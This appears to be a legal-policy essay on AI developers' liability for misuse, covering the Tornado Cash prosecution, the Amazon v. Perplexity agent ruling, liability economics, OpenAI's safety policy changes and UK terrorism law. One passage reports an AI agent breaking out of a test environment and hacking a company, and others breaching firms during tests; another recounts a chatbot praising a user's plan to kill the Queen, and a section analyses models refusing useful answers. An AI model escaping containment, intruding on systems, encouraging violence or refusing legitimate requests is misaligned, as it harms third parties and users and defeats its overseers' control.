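No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone for publishing weights. The nearest precedent is the case against Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that pools many people's deposits so that outsiders can't tell whose money went where. Tornado Cash uses smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a public network. Even the founders couldn't change its central contracts or turn them off.

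In 2023 a federal grand jury in New York indicted Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, two founders of the crypto mixer Tornado Cash. Storm faced charges of conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. According to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025), he knew of many cases in which criminals had used the mixer, involving more than $1 billion in all. He kept running the business after the FBI publicly linked one theft to North Korean hackers. The founders took out more than $12 million in profits.

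Storm's lawyers replied that Tornado Cash was open-source software that never took possession of anyone's money. They also said he had no agreement with criminals and no control over what users did, according to *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him. In August 2025 the jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges.

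Storm asked the judge to acquit him, and in March 2026 prosecutors said they would retry the two undecided charges, which together carry up to 40 years. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported in late August that the judge had set the retrial for 26 April 2027 and had not yet ruled on acquittal. His lawyers have also cited *Cox v. Sony*, which limited copyright liability to providers that induce infringement or tailor their service to it. *Cox* was a civil copyright case, so it doesn't control the criminal charges, but if the judge found it persuasive, that would also help developers of open-weight models.

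Much of the dispute is about whether Storm published a tool or ran a service. White, who writes a technology newsletter, notes that prosecutors have tried to avoid the argument that code is speech by saying Storm crossed from writing software to operating a service. Before the trial, the judge refused to dismiss the charges. According to *Opening Brief of Appellant Michael Lewellen* (Norris, Wenthold and colleagues, 2026), a brief for another software developer, she held that the money-transmitting offence doesn't require control of customers' funds. She relied partly on allegations that the founders paid for and controlled a website where people could use the mixer.

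A developer that only publishes weights is in a better position than Storm, because it runs nothing that users need. One that also sells technical support or runs a hosted version is more like him, at least for those services. The main charge against Storm has no close equivalent for AI, because distributing a model, unlike transmitting money, does not legally require a licence.

A related ruling helps developers more. The Treasury had put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, but in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the immutable contracts were not "property" that the Treasury could block. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The court reasoned that nobody could own code that nobody could control, and that the code was more like a tool than a service. A developer could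 similarly argue that a downloaded model is more like a tool, so the developer provides no continuing service. The property argument is weaker for model weights because a developer controls the files before publishing them.

### What the Justice Department has promised

Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, gave a speech on digital assets on 21 August 2025, about two weeks after Storm's conviction. He said that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent," should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse, and that prosecutors should charge the person who misused the tool. Just Security quotes him as adding that someone who merely contributes code to an open-source project, without the specific intent to assist a crime, is not criminally liable. He described the law as "technology neutral", so the principle should cover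 AI models too.

The more specific promise in the speech was much narrower. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, Galeotti said the department would decline new cases under one part of the money-transmitting law if the software was truly decentralized, only automated transfers between users, and gave no third party control of their assets. He said other charges might be appropriate if there was criminal intent. The department decided to retry Storm less than seven months later.

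Official assurances of this kind can also change. In 2019 the Treasury office that supervises money transmitters said that people who only supply anonymizing software are not money transmitters. Norris and colleagues argue that the Justice Department nevertheless began prosecuting such people in 2023. Their client Michael Lewellen, who has written software for charitable donations in cryptocurrency, sued in January 2025 for a ruling that he could publish it without being prosecuted. The government told the court that it "cannot disclaim an intent to prosecute".

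The judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because Lewellen faced no credible threat of prosecution. *Opinion & Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026) describes the earlier prosecutions as money laundering cases, whereas Lewellen disclaims any knowing transfer of criminal funds. It also relies on an April 2025 department memo about not targeting mixers for what their users do. Lewellen has appealed, but for now he has neither a binding promise that he won't be prosecuted nor a ruling on whether his software is lawful. An AI developer who wanted to know in advance whether publishing a model was lawful might have the same trouble. The department's policy doesn't restrain state prosecutors, such as Florida's, or families who sue.

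### Least control, least exposure

Under these rules, the developer with the least control over its model faces the lowest risk of liability, because it will usually know nothing about an attacker. Just Security's framework leads to the same result, because it associates liability for helping a user's crime with companies that run a model or build it into a service, not with those that only create one.

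The best reason to change the law is that a developer that publishes a model's weights chooses to give up control, knowing that publication is irreversible. It seems perverse for the law to treat that developer better than a competitor that monitored how its model was used and made a mistake.

One argument against liability is that blame usually depends on whether someone could have prevented the harm, and a developer can prevent very little once the weights are public. The developer could avoid liability for later misuse only by not publishing the weights, which would also deny them to researchers who need to examine the model and hospitals that don't want to send patients' records to another company. If a foreign developer offered a comparable model, a group that misused the model might have used that one instead. In that case, withholding the weights would not have prevented the harm.

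These objections are strong against holding a developer responsible for everything people do with its model, but weaker against holding it responsible for the decision to publish, which it fully controls. A rule could require careful testing before release and impose liability only if a developer ignored evidence that its model would add substantially to the risk of mass killing. Such a rule would not affect most open-weight models.

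### Who acts when an agent acts

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, was the first in which a federal appeals court considered how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the Act in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

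The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. It reasoned that "whoever" means a person, that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user was the person accessing Amazon's computers. This reasoning depended on how the product worked. According to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*, the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's device to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

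The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case.

A different design might make the developer the person who gains access. Many agents run on their developer's servers, which connect directly to other companies' sites. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at oral argument that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. In a comment on McCarthy's article, Goldman expects courts to look closely at how a provider helps its users. He thinks the provider becomes the one who acts at some "currently invisible line".

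Sometimes no person chose the unlawful act. In July 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI agent had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models had breached three companies during security tests. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, reports a general view that prosecutors are unlikely to bring hacking charges, partly because the law requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. Robert Morris, whose 1988 program spread across the early internet and crashed many computers, was found guilty even though he hadn't meant to crash them, but he had meant his program to enter other people's machines. A developer that sends out an agent knowing it will probably break into other computers would be closer to Morris's position than a developer whose test environment fails unexpectedly.

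### Doing a task and answering a question

If a model explains how to keep accounts, a court has to decide whether the explanation is training, expert advice or general knowledge. An agent that keeps the accounts itself is providing what most people would call a service. Linda Hamilton, the bookkeeper in *Halberstam v. Welch*, was liable for doing a burglar's paperwork, not for teaching him how to do it. The factors in her case also tend to count more heavily against the developer of an agent, because an agent can do more of the work than a chatbot, continue for weeks and still be running during the attack.

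Developers' free-speech and publisher-immunity defences are also weaker when an agent acts for a user. Paying an invoice or renting a flat isn't speech in any ordinary sense, and a victim who sues over a payment isn't treating the developer as the publisher of somebody else's information. Causation may be easier to prove too when the agent itself carries out the harmful step, because the user's criminal decision came earlier and can't interrupt what followed.

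Developers will cite the Ninth Circuit's ruling and say that the user performed the task with a tool. That may be a good answer to a claim that the developer committed the crime itself, but it is weak against a claim of aiding and abetting, which already treats the user as the main wrongdoer and the developer as someone who helped. The comparison with a tool is also strained when the agent runs on the developer's servers, because a toolmaker doesn't operate the tool during the crime.

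An agent's autonomy does not show that its developer had the required mental state. An agent may finish a long task before anyone at the developer has looked at it. If it ran ordinary errands for an unknown attacker, the developer would still not have knowingly helped him. The developer might have more trouble defending a negligence claim, because a company can often check a payment or purchase, or ask for confirmation, before the agent completes it.

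When the agent uses published weights and runs on the user's own computer, the developer can't make those checks either. The banks and shops the agent deals with may be the only companies able to notice anything.

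## How liability affects spending on safety

Courts decide who pays only after an attack, but expecting to pay can change what a developer does beforehand. It might test a model for longer, hire more people to read flagged conversations, or decide not to publish the weights. It might also train the model to refuse more questions, or arrange to know less about its users. Its choice depends largely on what the law makes it pay for.

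### The economic model of accidents

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave an influential account of how liability affects care in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The more a firm spends on precautions, the less likely an accident becomes, but each further dollar buys a smaller reduction in risk because the cheapest and most effective precautions usually come first. Society is best off if the firm keeps spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

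A firm that cares only about profit stops spending on safety when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in damages. If victims always collect in full, it stops at the point that is best for society. But some victims never sue, and others lose because they can't prove what the firm knew. The firm then expects to pay for only part of the harm, so it spends too little on safety.

In symbols, let x be the firm's spending on safety, L the size of the harm and p(x) the probability that it happens. Assume that spending reduces the probability like this:

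p(x) = p₀ · e^(−kx)

Here p₀ is the probability if the firm spends nothing, and k measures how much good each dollar does. If q is the chance that the firm has to pay when the harm occurs, the firm chooses x to minimize:

x + q · p(x) · L

The cost to society is the same expression with q = 1, because somebody bears the whole harm whether or not the firm pays. Setting the derivative to zero gives the firm's choice:

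x = ln(k · q · p₀ · L) / k

If this comes out negative, the firm spends nothing.

The figures in this example are invented. A model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster (p₀ = 0.02), and k is 0.05 per $1 million, so each extra $1 million spent on safety removes about 5 percent of the remaining risk.

| Chance that the firm pays (q) | Spending on safety | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
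|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best for society) | $46 million | 0.2% | $20 million | $66 million |
| 0.2 | $14 million | 1% | $100 million | $114 million |
| 0.1 | Nothing | 2% | $200 million | $200 million |

Halving q from 0.2 to 0.1 ends the spending, because even the first dollar spent would save the firm only a dollar in damages. Nobody knows the true values for a real model, and developers also spend on safety for reasons outside the example, such as their reputation and the beliefs of their staff. But the example shows why it matters that most rules about helpers require proof of what a company's employees knew, since this requirement makes q close to zero for an attack by a stranger.

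Negligence law raises q because victims don't have to prove knowledge. It also gives the firm a stronger incentive than the table shows, since a firm that meets the court's standard of care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Suppose courts require $46 million in safety spending. With the same invented figures, meeting that standard is the firm's cheapest choice as long as falling short would leave it with at least a 37 percent chance of having to pay for a disaster. So a negligence rule can produce the right amount of spending even if most victims fail to collect.

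To find a developer negligent, a court has to know which precautions a careful developer would have taken, and for new models the developers themselves may not know. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes the need to prove negligence and the strict limits on punitive damages as the two main gaps in current law. Weil would make developers strictly liable. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares building frontier AI systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities that already carry strict liability.

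Another advantage of strict liability, which Shavell identified, is that a firm has to count all the expected harm when it decides whether to release the model at all. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm doesn't pay for the $20 million of expected harm that remains after it has spent $46 million, so it can ignore that harm when it makes this decision.

### Harms larger than the company

The model assumes that the firm can pay. If the firm in the example is certain to lose in court but has only $2 billion, it can pay at most a fifth of the cost of the harm. It therefore spends the same $14 million on safety as a rich firm that expects to pay one time in five.

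The largest developers have much more than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money Anthropic had on hand in late October at $131 billion. That would cover a $10 billion judgment, though the company had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. But if a court valued each life at $10 million, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, more than 75 times what Anthropic had. Weil points out in Noema that once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

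Weil would make the company pay for such disasters before they happen. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes to "pull forward" the expected cost through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. A court would add them after a near miss, meaning a smaller incident that arose from the same danger and that the company can pay for. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay damages about equal to the harm they expect to cause.

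Another invented example shows how this would work. A model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $1 billion, none of which victims could realistically collect. The same weakness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $50 million incident. If R is the expected harm that nobody could collect and s is the chance of the smaller incident, the punitive award should be:

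D = R / s = $1 billion / 0.1 = $10 billion

Before releasing the model, the company would then expect to pay $1 billion for the catastrophe, plus $5 million for the incident itself.

An American court could hardly make such an award today. It would be 200 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. And a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, when experts' own estimates may differ by a factor of a thousand.

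In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that a company facing huge awards for near misses might work hard to prevent them and do little about the catastrophe. For example, it might train a model to refuse crude requests for weapons, which cause most of the small incidents, while leaving it useful to an expert who could kill thousands. Weil would therefore make the award depend heavily on whether precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that the method works poorly for catastrophes unlikely to come with any warning. He also accepts that courts couldn't sensibly make a leading developer pay for harm its rivals cause when they hurry to catch up.

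### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities, according to an announcement of his February talk (Harvard College, 2026). An insurer that stood to lose billions would have good reason to inspect the developer's safety work and charge more if it was poor. Victims could also collect from the insurer if the developer went bankrupt.

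Insurers may not want to cover AI developers. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

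Insurers have also been moving to limit their coverage of more ordinary AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

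An insurance exclusion affects rich and poor companies differently. A rich developer without insurance has to pay for any harm from its own funds, so it has more reason to be careful. A start-up that a claim would bankrupt anyway has little to lose by being uninsured, and the exclusion removes an insurer that might have supervised it. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban the model. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957 and solved it by requiring operators to buy what cover they could get and capping their liability at a set amount.

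California law bars insurers from covering a policyholder's wilful wrongdoing, so a developer that deliberately helped an attacker would probably have to pay the victims itself, even if it were well insured.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned that its most capable models could give useful help to people seeking dangerous weapons and that its safeguards could fail. A severe incident could then expose the company to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. Anthropic also warned that delaying or restricting a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position, which is part of x in the model above. Companies disclose risks partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned, so the filing is weak evidence of how much Anthropic expects to pay. It does suggest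 that Anthropic's managers see risks to the business whether or not they test for longer.

### Rules that discourage looking

Monitoring users can prevent attacks, but it also creates records of what the company's staff knew. If liability depends on knowledge, victims of an attack that the company fails to prevent can use those records as evidence against it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that misuse of a hosted model causes $200 million of expected harm a year. If the company doesn't monitor its users, it almost never knows about an attacker, and victims collect only 5 percent of the time. Monitoring would prevent half the harm, but victims of the remaining attacks would often find that a reviewer had seen something, so they would collect 30 percent of the time.

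| | Expected harm | Chance of paying (q) | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring, and liability requires knowledge | $200 million | 0.05 | $10 million |
| Monitoring | $100 million | 0.3 | $30 million |
| No monitoring, and failing to monitor is negligent | $200 million | 0.6 | $120 million |

If liability requires knowledge, monitoring saves society $100 million but triples the company's expected liability, not counting reviewers' pay. If courts treat failure to monitor as negligence, a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay $120 million, and monitoring reduces that by $90 million. With these figures, monitoring lowers the company's expected liability only if a company that doesn't monitor would have to pay more than 15 percent of the time.

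Two early American rulings gave online services a legal reason not to review the content they carried. In 1991 a federal judge in New York held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it hadn't reviewed the contents and had no reason to know about them. Four years later a New York state judge held that its competitor Prodigy was legally the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened its message boards for offensive material. Congress passed Section 230 largely to remove this disincentive, but a chatbot's developer probably can't rely on that law for answers its model generates.

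A developer can keep monitoring and still limit what it knows. It could let software close dangerous accounts without any employee reading them, keep conversations for only a few days, or tell reviewers to write short notes. Some of these choices also have innocent reasons. Deleting conversations quickly, for example, protects users' privacy. Automatic closure stops the model from helping an attacker, but then nobody understands the threat well enough to call the police. These arrangements would rarely count as wilful blindness.

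A company can also employ too few people to review conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review. Reviewers cost money whatever the law is, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI was avoiding knowledge. But if liability depends on what a company knows, understaffing the team saves on salaries and can also reduce the company's liability, because it learns less.

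### Evidence from other industries

Most research on liability and safety concerns manufacturers. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers in the early 1980s and found that, over most of the range of liability costs, those with higher costs did more research on their products. The relationship reversed at the highest costs, which suggests that companies improve a product when liability is moderate but abandon it when liability is extreme.

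*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) offers a closer comparison for developers of open-weight models. In the 1980s a company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon made by DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which was much richer. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them was expensive, and it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants then fell compared with patents for other medical devices. Like DuPont, a developer that publishes a model's weights supplies a general-purpose product to people it doesn't control and may be the only defendant with money, so the risk of being sued can change its behaviour even if it expects to win.

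FOSTA, the 2018 law that narrowed Section 230, shows how online companies react to new liability. It removed some of their protection against claims over sex trafficking and created a new crime of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Two days after the Senate passed it, Craigslist closed its whole American personals section, including ordinary dating ads. The Government Accountability Office reported that federal prosecutors had used the new crime only once by March 2021. It also found that much of the market had moved to sites abroad, where investigators had more trouble getting evidence. Part of that move was due to the government's seizure of Backpage, the largest site, a few days before the President signed the law.

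Material support law has had similar effects on speech with even less enforcement. In *The Long Online Shadow of the Material Support Law*, Douek finds no public sign that the government intends to prosecute a social media platform under § 2339B, and no court has decided how the section applies to one. Yet almost all platforms ban content connected with terrorist groups, often using lists that closely follow the State Department's. Many also forbid independent praise of those groups, although such praise remains lawful under *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*.

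The harm has fallen mainly on people who were not terrorists. After YouTube introduced software to find terrorist propaganda, it deleted hundreds of thousands of videos documenting human rights abuses in Syria and elsewhere. In 2021 Facebook removed posts that mentioned the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites, because its systems confused the name with that of a designated group. A review commissioned by Meta found unintentional bias affecting Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, and attributed it partly to how the company understood its duties under material support law.

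Platforms had other motives, as Douek acknowledges. Most users don't want to see violent propaganda, advertisers don't want to appear beside it, and politicians had spent years demanding its removal. Douek's best evidence that the law had its own effect comes from companies that advertise their tolerance. Rumble, a video site that markets itself to people removed from other platforms, bans support for groups that the American or Canadian government has designated. Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, tells its users that the law requires it to exclude posts by terrorist organizations. Zoom cancelled several events with Leila Khaled, a member of a designated Palestinian group, and its representatives admitted they didn't know whether hosting her would be illegal.

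A chatbot developer could react in the same way, by closing the account of anyone whose name resembles one on a list or by training its model to avoid talking about Hezbollah. Current models interpret context much better than the software that confused a mosque with a militia, so they should make fewer such mistakes. But better software won't help if the company decides that serving a customer it has doubts about isn't worth the risk.

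### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has changed its rules on violence several times since 2025. Lawsuits probably explain some of the changes, but the dates and details suggest other causes too.

In 2025, after parents blamed ChatGPT for a teenager's suicide, OpenAI said that human reviewers who found an imminent danger to others "may refer it to law enforcement", according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. It later loosened its criteria. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government in a letter of 26 February that "several months ago" the company had stopped requiring a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it would make a referral. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June 2025, which belonged to the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The change seems to have come before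 the shooting, in which case neither the shooting nor the resulting lawsuits caused it.

O'Leary's letter also included new promises that OpenAI would set up a direct contact for the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and refer people in distress to local services. She wrote the letter two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers, who had warned that they would legislate if the company didn't act, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). The families didn't sue in California until two months later, and O'Leary attributed the police contact to the ministers' request. Regulation, or the threat of it, best explains these promises.

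Liability is a more plausible cause of the changes OpenAI announced next. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) appeared on 28 April, a week after Florida announced its criminal investigation of the company and the evening before NPR (2026) reported the first California suits. OpenAI described a process in which software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and specialists investigate the most serious cases. It had previously said that it "may" refer imminent threats to the police, but now wrote that "we notify law enforcement". It also said that it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognize warning signs that appear only over a long conversation or several conversations. The widow suing over the Florida State University shooting alleges that ChatGPT failed at something close to this.

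At least one report led to an arrest. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. In May, local police received two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, and checked that she was safe. She showed them harassing messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the police had good reason to investigate.

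On 30 October OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure, so the number doesn't show whether referrals rose after the suits.

The same announcement included new refusals. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even if it is available elsewhere. It will not reconstruct how an attacker got his weapons or compare in detail the harm different attacks caused. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing suggests violent intent. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening.

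These limits address conduct like that alleged in the lawsuits. The Florida State gunman had asked how many victims it takes to attract national coverage, and a limit on comparing attacks addresses questions of that sort. The announcement came eight weeks after the 30 new Tumbler Ridge complaints described in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). But OpenAI had other reasons to act. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), a group of states had subpoenaed it in June over harm to users, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Eight states had also sued it on 14 October. These causes reinforce one another, because lawsuits bring out documents and chat logs, newspapers publish them, and politicians read the coverage.

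OpenAI also argues in court that ChatGPT's answers were available elsewhere, but it has now restricted some answers that are available elsewhere. Plaintiffs will want to tell a jury about this. A federal rule of evidence generally stops them from using a safety measure adopted after an injury to prove negligence or a product defect, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make improvements. Plaintiffs can use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

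The rule doesn't cover measures that a company adopted before the injury. If OpenAI loosened its referral criteria before February 2026, the Tumbler Ridge families can ask why it didn't apply them to the accounts it had recently closed for violence. So a company that improves its policy may create evidence against itself if it doesn't also review its old cases.

### Too many refusals or too little safety

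Critics of broad liability expect it to make AI models refuse useful answers, and the economic model supports this prediction once it includes the value of an answer to the person who asked. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million people a year ask a certain question about household chemicals. Each would gain $1 from the answer, of which the developer earns 5 cents, and misuse causes $200,000 of expected harm a year. Society gains $800,000 a year if the AI model answers, but a developer liable for all the harm would earn $50,000 and owe $200,000, so it would make the model refuse.

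A negligence rule handles this case better. The burden of refusing includes the $1 million that users would lose, which is more than the expected harm, so a court that applied the rule correctly would not find answering negligent. Strict liability for every answer seems likely to produce too many refusals. It makes more sense where innocent people would lose little from a refusal, as with requests for detailed help making a weapon that could kill thousands.

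Supporters of liability reply that without it developers will spend too little on safety. The two positions are compatible, because a company can refuse too many harmless questions while employing too few people to review dangerous accounts. OpenAI's conduct gives some support to both. A historian who asks ChatGPT how a past attacker got his guns will now learn less than she would from an old newspaper, and the Pulitzer Center's account suggests that OpenAI's reviewers had too much to read.

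Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that injury suits should mostly fill gaps until regulators can set rules for frontier AI. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he thinks liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Regulation and liability are both needed because each handles some cases better. A regulator can require a precaution even if victims could never collect damages, which is an advantage when the harm would exceed what the company could pay. Liability works better for precautions that only the developer knows about, because no official has to think of them first.

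The effect on users also depends on what plaintiffs can sue over. If they can sue over individual answers, the developer's cheapest precaution is to have the model refuse, which costs almost nothing. If they can sue because the developer let a banned user return or left a serious flag unread for a month, a refusal is no defence. The developer then has to spend money on detection and reviewers, which most users would never notice.

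## Foreign law and proposed American laws

Legislatures can decide directly which precautions the law rewards. Britain, the European Union and Canada have begun to do this for AI. American lawmakers have proposed both increasing developers' liability and shielding them from it.

### The Windsor Castle intruder

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. According to the BBC (2023), he told the officer who found him that he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it said it was impressed, and it called his purpose of killing the Queen "very wise".

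Chail pleaded guilty to a treason offence, carrying an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five on licence, according to ObiterJ (2023), a legal blog. Psychiatrists disagreed about his state of mind. One who had treated him thought his relationship with Sarai was relevant to a diagnosis of psychosis, but a prosecution expert said he had planned carefully and had not fundamentally lost touch with reality.

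The conversation resembles the urging-model case, except that Chail raised the killing himself and Sarai approved. British law looks much better suited to such facts than *Brandenburg*. Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* covers a statement if a reasonable person would probably understand it as direct or indirect encouragement of terrorism. Praising past attacks can be enough if the audience would take the praise as a call to imitate them. The publisher doesn't have to intend this, because recklessness is enough. The attack doesn't have to be imminent, and no one has to have been encouraged. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

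However, the encouragement offence requires someone to publish the statement to members of the public, and Sarai's messages went only to Chail. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation until November 2026, calls such a private conversation a "closed loop" in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025). He concludes that neither the user nor the chatbot's maker commits the offence, however extreme the messages are. If a chatbot posted the same words on a public site, prosecutors would still struggle to show that any person knew what it was about to post. The lower mental-state requirement therefore makes little difference to developers.

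### Information useful to a terrorist

British law covers operational help more fully. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. The person doesn't have to be planning an attack. Hall thinks the section would cover a user who obtained a chatbot's advice on ramming a vehicle into people on a bridge.

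This offence doesn't cover the developer of a general-purpose model just because the model can give such advice. Hall would apply it to someone who possesses a model specially adapted for planning attacks. If that person also intends to help attackers, they commit the more serious offence of preparing acts of terrorism. In the downloaded-model case, these offences could apply to the group that retrained the model but not to the original developer. Another offence, sharing terrorist publications, requires only recklessness, but Hall reads it as limited to publications that already exist, which excludes a model's future answers.

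The Serious Crime Act 2007 is a greater danger to a hosted service. It punishes someone who does an act capable of assisting certain offences, believing that another person will commit the offence and that the act will assist it. Hall doubts that prosecutors could prove this belief about the maker of a general model. They would have a better chance if staff had read a user's request for attack instructions and kept serving the user, because the Act doesn't require staff to have wanted an attack. But English courts usually convict a company only if a senior manager is guilty, so a junior reviewer's belief might not be enough.

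Britain also has a duty to report that could apply to the flagged-account case. Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, anyone who knows or believes they have information that might help prevent an act of terrorism must tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable, unless they have a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is ten years. But terrorism here means violence intended to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so the duty wouldn't cover a school shooting committed out of personal grievance.

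Hall considered a new offence of making or supplying a terrorist chatbot, similar to the existing offence for hacking tools, but found it hard to draft. English juries can treat virtual certainty as intent, and a developer with millions of users may be virtually certain that somebody will use its model to produce terrorist content. An offence based on intent could therefore cover every major developer and, Hall notes, the maker of a word processor. If the offence covered only programs designed to produce terrorist content, prosecutors would find it very hard to prove that a program was designed for that purpose. Hall preferred to target programs designed to stir up hatred over race, religion or sexuality.

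He also acknowledged that he knew of no chatbot built to radicalise people and saw little evidence that new law was currently needed. As home secretary, Mahmood (2025) replied in *Response to the 2023 annual report* that existing law was hard to apply to developers and that her department was considering legislation. The government has since commissioned a review of section 1, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer's website*.

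### The Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires some online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company for weak precautions without proving what anyone knew about a particular attacker. But the Act was written mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases and can't generate pornography.

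The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, gave ministers a way to close this gap. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, ministers can extend the Online Safety Act to AI services to reduce harm from illegal AI content, or from the use of AI to commit or facilitate "priority offences", which include terrorism offences. Companies could face fines of up to 10 percent of global revenue. Such rules could cover private conversations like Chail's, which the encouragement offence does not cover.

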